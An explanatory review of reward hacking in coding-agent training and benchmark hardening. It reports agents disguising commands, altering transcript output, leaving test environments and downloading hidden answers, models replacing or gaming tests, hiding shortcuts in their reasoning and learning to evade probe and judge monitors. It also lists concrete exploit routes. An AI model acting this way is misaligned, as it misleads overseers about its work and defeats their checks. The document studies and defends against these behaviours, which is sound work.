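No test will find every flaw, so the operator also has to watch the run, using records that the agent can't change. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their commands. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it supplied. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but a monitor that relied only on such a transcript could miss a more careful falsification.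 Network traffic recorded outside the sandbox provides a separate check.

It must also be possible to end a run even if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI is building tools to stop a whole type of evaluation at once, and is working on automatic shutdown when staff don't answer an alert quickly.

So far, outsiders have had little chance to check these repairs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, left test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be allowed to run the models and analyze their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model that led the attack, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, training and planned fixes.

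## What does a model learn when shortcuts are rewarded?

When an attempt that used a shortcut gets a high reward, training makes the model more likely to use the shortcut again on that task, and then on other tasks that allow it. A model that gets rewards without doing the work might also become a worse programmer, or it might start to misbehave in situations that have nothing to do with code.

### How a shortcut takes over

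Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for compiling, but it could also replace the tests with its own. Nobody told the model it could do this. Before training, it solved about 20% of the problems. Wong and colleagues ran the training ten times with the data in different orders, and in every run the model came to use the shortcut more often than it solved problems. Unlike an honest solution, the shortcut works on every problem, so each success with it strengthens the same behavior.

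Training can reward a shortcut only if the model tries it, so it matters what the model already knows. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard competition problems, using a grader with three known weaknesses. In one version, the system prompt described the weaknesses; in the other, it left them out, but the models had already trained on synthetic documents about the testing software. All four models learned to exploit the grader in both versions. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the models' programs passed this grader more and more often, but a stricter grader without those weaknesses still failed nearly all of them.

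Training can also reinforce bad habits that aren't cheating. Many harnesses answer a malformed command with a hint and let the agent continue. If the agent then passes, the malformed command gets the same credit as the rest of the attempt. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on the same 160 tasks to see whether it would keep what it had learned. With such a harness, its success rate rose to about 70% and then collapsed. Liu and colleagues then made any malformed command end the attempt with zero reward. The rate reached 74.5% but later collapsed too, and the model again had trouble with the command format. The program that reads the commands had been silently repairing some malformed ones, so they could still earn a reward. After Liu and colleagues added a check of the model's raw output, the success rate no longer collapsed.

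### Does it spread beyond code?

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) is the best-known evidence that rewarding shortcuts can cause "emergent misalignment," in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly elsewhere too. The models in the study learned about known ways to fool testing software, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks then led them to use that knowledge. Rajan cites the study for the finding that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalizes to broader misalignment. Hu and colleagues, who copied much of the study's design, report that a model's reasoning was sometimes misaligned while its final answer looked safe, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the problem.

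Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their own models, where the code contained a shortcut but the written reasoning didn't admit it. In the version with synthetic documents, the reasoning left out the shortcut or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models, and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma. A reviewer who trusts the written reasoning will therefore miss many shortcuts. The reward did not encourage concealment, and some of these omissions may only mean that small models describe their own code poorly. But one of the Qwen models, trained with the weaknesses in its prompt, could identify the shortcuts as reward hacking when asked, and described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

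It is less clear how often this wider change happens in ordinary training. Wong and colleagues avoided using prompts or synthetic documents to prime their models to cheat, because priming may affect how well the results apply to other environments. But they didn't test their models for unrelated bad behavior, so their work isn't evidence for or against Anthropic's finding. The kind of shortcut probably matters too. A model can recognize disabling the tests as cheating, but not submitting a buggy program that happens to pass, so there is less reason to expect that rewarding the buggy program would change its behavior elsewhere.

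### Rewards for honest mistakes

Such accidental passes are common when tests are weak, and some end up in training data, as Rajan found. Rajan's audit doesn't show how they affect a model. Zhang tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a later version with about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the problems, in five runs with the original tests as the reward and five with only the extra tests. Everything else stayed the same, and Zhang registered the main comparison before collecting the data.

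Models trained with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than models trained with the extra tests. But on 292 problems that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5%). The rest included correct programs that failed because of faults in the extra tests.

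The harm was small because the model doesn't seem to have learned new mistakes. False passes made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the beginning, and the untrained model already made most of the same errors. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a repeatable trick.

The rewards could have pushed the model toward wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the programs that passed were wrong, so they received all the positive credit. But a mistake that the tests miss on one problem rarely helps on the next. This is probably the main difference from Wong and colleagues' experiment, where the same shortcut worked everywhere.

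Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps instead of 400, and again found no growth in false passes. For one of them, however, the statistical test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. The main result is also limited, because both groups improved by less than 3 points on the new problems, which left little progress for weak tests to undermine. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

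The pattern of grading errors seems to matter more than their number. Zhang cites a study in which models trained with up to 15% random grading errors performed almost as well, because such errors average out. A weak test's errors don't average out, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also cited by Zhang, consistent false passes did far more damage than random ones, and training sometimes collapsed.

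### Stronger tests for repository tasks

Weak tests appear to do more harm on larger tasks. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 repository tasks whose original tests had accepted a plausible but wrong patch. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5% up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
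| Training tasks "mastered" by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

A task counted as mastered when all eight attempts in a group passed, and training then stopped using it. The model trained with the original tests mastered more tasks but did worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues treat the gap in mastered tasks, 11.9 percentage points or about 580 tasks, as an estimate of how much of that mastery was false. The true number could be lower, because stronger tests may also reject some correct patches.

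Scores on a benchmark that the model didn't train on are better evidence, and on that benchmark the model trained with stronger tests scored higher at every step where Liu and colleagues compared the two. Most of their comparisons rest on a single training run, so a lead of a few points may be partly luck. In a second comparison, training on 7,500 tasks that had passed an audit of their instructions and tests also produced a better model than training on 7,500 tasks that had failed it.

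These results are compatible with Zhang's. Every task in Liu and colleagues' experiment had weak tests, while Zhang's check before training flagged only 77 of the 250 problems. Liu and colleagues' model also improved much more, from 47.4% to over 59%, so there was more improvement for bad rewards to reduce.

Weak tests evidently don't prevent learning. In a separate run on 3,606 unmodified tasks, Liu and colleagues' model reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after they fixed other problems in their training system. For a developer whose training is unstable, fixing such problems may be more urgent than improving the tests.

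### Can one agent pick up a shortcut from another?

Agents increasingly share code, plans and notes, so a shortcut that one model learned in training can reach models that were never rewarded for it. Hu and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to alter how the testing software reports results. They gave other models 3 or 10 of its passing programs as examples from a teammate, then asked them to solve different problems. The table shows how often the receiving model used a shortcut on its first attempt, and on later attempts after the first had failed.

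| Receiving model | First attempt, 3 examples | First attempt, 10 examples | After a failure, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The last column covers only problems where the first attempt failed, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It still shows that GPT-5.5's near-zero rate on first attempts was misleading. Several weaker models rarely copied the shortcut, perhaps because they didn't recognize or couldn't reproduce it.

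A model could copy the shortcut without intending to cheat, because the file containing it looks like ordinary test infrastructure, which a developer might also reuse from a teammate. Another shortcut, which made the program exit early, looked out of place and spread less. Seeing the examples didn't change the models' parameters, so the models should behave as before once the examples are removed. But if a developer later trained the models on their passing programs, the models could learn to use the shortcut without examples.

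Hu and colleagues also worked out when a shortcut spreads along a chain of agents, each learning from the previous one's passing programs. Suppose a small share *x* of those programs contain the shortcut, and an agent reads *k* of them. On average, it sees *k* × *x* examples of the shortcut. If it copies a single example with probability *θ*, it will use the shortcut in about *k* × *x* × *θ* of its attempts. Dividing by *u*, the rate at which it passes without such examples, gives the shortcut's share among the next agent's examples:

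next share ≈ *R* × *x*, where *R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*

The shortcut spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, with five examples and a 5% chance of copying, *R* is 0.5 for an agent that passes half the time, but 1.25 for one that passes 20% of the time. A shortcut spreads more easily on hard tasks because fewer honest solutions dilute it. The formula holds only while the shortcut's share is small.

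In tests on hard problems, the early-exit shortcut became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even though the agent that started it left after the first step. Comments justifying the shortcut also became more frequent and more persuasive. Shortcuts spread through written plans too. When the Qwen model planned the work and revised its plans after failures, Llama 3.3 70B used a shortcut on 40.9% of problems. With an untrained planner, none of the models receiving the plans used shortcuts on more than 1% of problems.

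Code review reduces the problem. When Hu and colleagues asked agents to check whether their own code really solved the task, every model used fewer shortcuts, but most still used some. Hu and colleagues also tried separate reviewing agents, which accepted or rejected each program and blocked most of the shortcuts. Most of these reviewers accepted more shortcuts when they knew the code had passed the faulty grader, so a reviewer should probably not see that result. The strictest reviewers also rejected some correct solutions.

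### Penalties during training

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaw in the environment that allows a shortcut, since a shortcut that no longer works gets no reward. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about, and finding and fixing them takes work before training starts. A monitor that looks for shortcuts during training could catch some that developers missed.

The simplest use of a monitor is to subtract points when it detects a shortcut. Wong and colleagues give the expected rewards for a monitor that is right 90% of the time, when the model can honestly solve 35% of the problems. Their figures match a penalty of 3 points, the same as the reward for passing:

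shortcut: 3 + 0.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

honest attempt: (0.35 × 3) + 0.5 − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

The last term in the second line is there because the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. Honest work pays better in this case. More generally, under these rewards it pays better if

accuracy of the monitor > 1 − (honest success rate / 2)

For a model that solves 35% of the problems, the monitor must therefore be more than 82.5% accurate. At a success rate of 20%, the threshold rises to 90%. If the penalty is half as large, even a perfect monitor isn't enough, because a shortcut still earns 2 points when caught, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that light penalties didn't stop the shortcut at all.

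The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, but a real monitor makes the same errors repeatedly, and a model can learn to exploit them. Wong and colleagues tested two monitors, a language model judge and a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate at the start. With the judge, the model's shortcuts more often came with explanations that made them look harmless. With the probe, the model first found shortcuts that the probe missed, then changed its internal activity so that the probe no longer detected them.

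A developer who asks a second judge may still miss this. In three runs where the first judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. More capable judges were harder to fool. The model solved 19.4% of the problems after training with the strongest judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the weakest.

OpenAI had already found in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (March 2025) that penalizing a model for shortcuts it reveals in its visible reasoning can teach it to disguise its reasoning while still taking the shortcuts. Wong and colleagues trained their model without written reasoning, so their results show that penalties can also backfire when the monitor checks only the answers or the model's internal activity.

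Heavier penalties suppressed the shortcut more reliably but made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor. In the harshest version, where the penalty was twice as large and grew with the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of the runs.

### Filters and easier problems

A trainer can drop a suspicious attempt from the data instead of penalizing it. The model then gets less information about what the monitor flags. When Wong and colleagues did this with a probe as the monitor, the model no longer changed its internal activity to avoid detection. But shortcuts that the probe missed still earned the full reward, and some models learned those. With a language-model judge, filtering worked no better than penalties.

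A trainer can also add easier problems so that honest work earns reward more often. In Wong and colleagues' experiment without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60% when the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start instead of 20%. Where hacking occurred, it began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. The loophole remains, however, and developers can't train only on easy problems if they want models that can solve hard ones.

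The remedies work better together. In one of the study's other environments, the model wrote biographies and learned to invent facts because the grader rewarded detail. An ordinary judge had no effect, but a stronger judge that flagged more cases, combined with easier problems, suppressed the inventions completely. Even so, Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance somewhat. They tested only one small model, and each environment had one known loophole. Real training may have many loopholes at once, including some that no monitor has been built to detect.

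### Permitting or forbidding the shortcut

Developers can also use *inoculation prompting*, where the training prompt permits or even requests the shortcut. The idea is that a model that follows instructions isn't learning to break rules, so the habit should be less likely to spread to other behavior. But the shortcut still earns a reward, so the model gets no better at the actual work and may keep using the shortcut after training, when the prompt no longer permits it.

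Forbidding a shortcut doesn't reliably prevent it if the grader still rewards it. Hu and colleagues trained models with five prompts, which ranged from asking for the shortcuts to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the shortcuts but didn't eliminate them, and under those prompts the models often hid or disguised what they were doing. This result is more worrying than the earlier finding that some agents ignore such instructions during a test, because here training rewarded the models for ignoring them. Hu and colleagues measured only what the models did on programming problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether permitting shortcuts keeps bad behavior from spreading beyond code.

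## How are faulty environments found and repaired?

Methods for finding faults in these environments range from two short test runs per task to hundreds of hours of work by engineers.

### Two runs that every task should survive

The check that takes the least machine time grades two patches whose correct verdicts are already known. The reference solution should pass; if it fails, the task may be impossible under the current conditions. An empty patch should fail, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing. Yan and colleagues' version at Amazon takes 0.06 to 0.14 machine-hours per task, or about four to eight minutes.

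A task that passes the check can break later, so the check is worth repeating. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 12 that had changed after release because they depended on package versions, public services or web pages. Low-cost language models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which tasks had this problem. Rerunning the reference solution detects any change that stops it from working.

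The two runs can't show how the grader treats any other patch. A grader can pass both even if it accepts most wrong patches or rejects every correct one that differs from the reference solution. A task can also pass both if its reference answer is wrong, like one that reviewers found in a benchmark called Lab-Bench. Neither run tests for leaks. The check at Amazon grades stored patches, so it also wouldn't reveal a fault in the step that extracts a patch from the agent's sandbox.

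If a task produces data, a developer can easily test its grader with deliberately wrong answers, as Rajan did with 780 corrupted outputs for a science benchmark. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, though all five had withstood a quick attack by Claude Sonnet 5.5. An agent with up to an hour per task also failed to exploit the four it finished. One of the five graders accepted a result that was 34% too large, a flaw that an attacker looking for an easy way to pass has little reason to discover.

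### Attackers that try to pass without doing the work

For code, a language model can look for wrong patches that the grader accepts. This is also cheap. Rajan's first attack on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost $1.43 in model fees. Fixing the grader is harder, because it must reject wrong patches without also rejecting legitimate solutions.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate both parts with three agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver:

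1. The solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. If they all fail, the loop skips the task, because the solver couldn't later show whether a repair had made it impossible.
2. The hacker tries up to three times to pass without doing the task, and sees its earlier failures. If no attempt succeeds, the loop ends.
3. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If it decides that the hacker really did the task, it changes nothing.
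4. The solver does the task honestly under the new grader. If it passes, the repair stays. Otherwise the loop discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired grader, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

The process has to be repeated because one task can have several ways to cheat. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by faking the driver packages, the display process or the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking any one of these methods would have left the other two available.

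Zhong and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,968 terminal tasks from five collections, without access to the graders' code, to see how common such openings are. The models hacked 323 of the tasks (16%). A model judge separated the hacks from honest solutions, and people who checked the first 49 hackable tasks found no mistakes.

The number of hackable tasks is uncertain, though. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 3,632 successful attacks but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks as hackable, or 22%. It counts 47 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks as hackable, compared with 13 in the other paper. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, one of the five collections, so they must have counted the Terminal-Bench tasks differently.

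The hacker-fixer loop worked best on KernelBench, where 100 tasks share one grader. A repair found on one task can protect all of them, so the fixers shared their repairs. The final grader for the task that Zhong and colleagues evaluated consisted entirely of code written for 13 other tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was used as both hacker and fixer. The repairs reduced the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had instructions for publicly known exploits, from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, which mostly need their own tests, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

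For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the fixed reference solution as the solver because it was cheaper than a model. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, but this went unnoticed because the reference solution doesn't load code that way.

The hacker in the loop can read the grader's code, which agents normally can't. On one KernelBench task, a hacker with this access slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got a recorded speed-up of 93,862. The trick did not appear in any of 49 attempts without access.

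*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an attacker that examines whole benchmarks. It works from a list of flaws seen in past incidents and produces an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. Running the exploit then shows whether the flaw is real. According to Rajan, BenchJack found 219 flaws of eight types in ten benchmarks.

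### Can a weaker model protect against a stronger one?

Developers have to use current models to secure environments that stronger future models may attack. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could make up for its lower capability with more rounds of attack and repair. Their system first moves grading to a separate sandbox. It runs the reference solution, records which files change, and uses that record to decide which files to copy from the agent's sandbox to the grading sandbox. The fixer can adjust that selection later.

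Each repair must then pass three checks. A model reviews it for weakened or altered requirements. Known honest solutions must still pass. A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader's code must also be able to do the task. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new solution failed because it needed a file that the system no longer copied.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked them. The table shows how often its attempts succeeded:

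| Type of attempt | Original | Separate grading sandbox | After 15 rounds at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints about known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The separate sandbox alone accounts for more than half of the improvement from 69.9% to 12.1%. The last row is less encouraging, especially for public benchmarks, because anyone can read their graders.

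The three checks made the grader slightly easier to attack but much fairer. Attacks with access to the code succeeded 63.1% of the time with the checks and 57.5% without them, but without the checks only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

The 102 tasks exclude any that Luna couldn't solve, so the results may not apply to the hardest tasks. On 155 automatically generated tasks from SETA, Opus 5's attacks without hints still succeeded 35.1% of the time after hardening, down from 90.1% before.

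### Audits of finished runs

An attack shows how an environment can be exploited, but finding which published scores are wrong requires an audit of the runs themselves. BenchJack got nearly full marks on nine of its ten benchmarks, but most agents that ran on them may have worked honestly.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing trajectories from stored runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent didn't solve the intended task, whether it used a shortcut or a weak grader accepted bad work. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the trajectory shows a specific way around the task, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link between that workaround and the grade.

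A program first marks suspicious events, such as searches of a repository's history. A model then judges every trajectory, including those without marks, and a second model challenges the verdict. If the two disagree, another model decides. To check this process, two of the researchers labeled 39 trajectories. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. This comparison excludes the eight trajectories that people found hard to judge, so the perfect match is weaker evidence that the models judge accurately.

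On a matched set of 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that stops cheating may fail the task instead and drop out of an audit of passes. This explains only a little of the fall for Claude, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But network access and other conditions differed between the runs, so the change may not come from the models alone.

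A trajectory also omits events the agent never sees, such as which files reached the grader. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) therefore records events in the software that runs the benchmark. Before a run, it traces how hidden information could reach the agent and how the agent could influence its grade. During the run, it records which of these paths the agent uses. It can then report a violation, an opening that this agent didn't use, no problem, or too little evidence to decide.

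A task can have a loophole that only some agents use. In one of the benchmark tasks, the agent has to work out which telecom records refer to the same company or person. One agent did this from the records, another downloaded the hidden answers, and both got full marks. Throwing out every result on the task would be unfair to the first agent.

To test BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues took 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and had people label them. Of these, 69% contained a shortcut. The collection deliberately includes runs in which somebody had prompted the agent to cheat, so 69% isn't the rate for all 31,000 runs.

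BenchShield was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had exploited a flaw, compared with 36% for a detector given only the transcript. It also found 77 to 100% of the known combinations of flaws from the task files alone, while BenchJack found 23 to 94%. But BenchShield can't fix a grader that checks too little. Zheng and colleagues considered six standard ways of isolating an agent, and none helped with weak criteria or with graders that award a pass when something breaks.

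### Testing the repair

Luo and colleagues found that replaying an old attack isn't enough to test whether a repair has blocked a shortcut found in an audit. In one of their three case studies, a repair stopped the recorded attack, but agents could still get the same protected information by another route. The researchers therefore had agents attempt the repaired tasks afresh and audited the new passes. After the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected information, and the judges considered every pass legitimate.

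A repair that adds a test can introduce a new fault. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits, and ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%), so using those tests would have marked correct work as wrong. For example, one test imported something from the wrong place, and another required the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

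A useful test must also reject the exploit. The model judge that Rajan used to predict this was wrong about half the time, and the table shows how:

| Tests that the judge said would block the exploit | Number |
|---|---|
| Passed the reference solution and rejected the exploit | 31 |
| Failed the reference solution | 14 |
| Passed both | 16 |
| Running the test couldn't settle it | 31 |

Discarding tests that fail on the reference solution removes the errors in the second row, but not those in the third. In the runs where Rajan applied this filter first, the judge was still wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be checked. In the run without it, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

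Rajan's own software also had faults that produced no error messages. If only part of a patch could be applied, one script dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. In some of the repair runs, the model wrote tests against the wrong exploits because a later experiment had overwritten the file of exploits.

The 61.9% comes from only eight tasks, with tests written by one fairly old model, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would do. A simple remedy, used in Rajan's later system, is to run each test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. The system found such a test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data.

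### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Repairing a whole benchmark can take a lot of work. Dan and colleagues began their repair of SWE-Bench Pro by fixing 40 images. An automated audit then flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised and rechecked the flagged tasks until about 700 tasks in total passed.

Two further audits still flagged 200 tasks. The first flagged 161 by having an agent compare each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, without running anything, and having a person review its findings. In the second, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed. Some faults are hard to find by reading because they appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

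Twenty-three engineers reviewed all the flags in 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. For each complaint, they had to say whether it was right and cite the relevant line. They could correct an instruction but never changed a hidden test to match one, because that would change what the benchmark measures. If the fault was in the tests or the image, the task went into quarantine.

Each corrected instruction then had to pass a *blind re-implementation*, in which a second engineer solved the task from the new text alone. This can reveal a missing requirement that the first engineer overlooked because they already knew the answer.

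Of the 200 flagged tasks, 68 ended up with repairs, 43 stayed as they were and 89 were dropped. A final review of the whole benchmark led to many more changes, mostly to the scripts that run the tests. The totals count each task once, under its main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or machine | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instruction | 119 | 22 |
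| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Dan and colleagues therefore repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. A repair doesn't necessarily mean that a task's old grades were wrong. In 223 tasks, for example, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that they ran just the necessary tests. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken is closer to a count of serious faults.

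SWE-Bench Pro V2 contains the remaining 642 tasks. For each task, the reference solution passes, an empty patch fails, and at least one leading model has succeeded. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The earlier audits had also looked for behavior that the tests didn't cover, but the attacker wrote wrong patches and ran them. Such an attack would have added little work to the 404 hours that experts had already spent. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan has since written a test that accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong patch.

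### A different approach in Terminal-Bench 2.1

Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, kept the other 61 unchanged, and released the result as version 2.1. Unlike Dan and colleagues, they were willing to change the tests.

One agent collects evidence from the task files, old trajectories and public bug reports. Another identifies the fault and proposes a repair, and a third reruns the reference solution and looks for mistakes in the proposal. The agents can only suggest changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decide which to accept.

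Human review is necessary because the agents make many mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues compared the agents' findings with the 28 tasks that were eventually repaired. Of the tasks the agents flagged, 57.1% were among the 28, and the agents found 71.4% of the 28. That means they flagged 35 tasks, 20 of them correctly, and missed 8 faulty ones. The comparison also favored the agents, because their earlier findings had helped decide which tasks to repair.

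A mismatch between the instruction and the tests affected 57% of the repaired tasks. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the grader failed any attempt that changed the database file at all. The instruction didn't mention this rule, so the repair added it. Changes in outside software or services affected 43% of the tasks, and tight limits on memory, time or other resources affected 29%. The new limits are at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need.

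Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and repaired versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and leaderboard positions by up to three places, but the overall ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the change on the repaired tasks. Agents had rarely passed these five before the repairs, often because the old tests rejected valid solutions.

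Terminal-Bench 2.1 can also still pass wrong work. Rajan reconstructed 142 passing attempts on version 2, mostly on tasks with thin tests, and found that four were wrong. None of the repairs in version 2.1 fixes the faults that let those four pass. Public bug reports were one of the main sources for the repairs, and developers have more reason to report a task that unfairly fails their agent than one that passes its wrong work.
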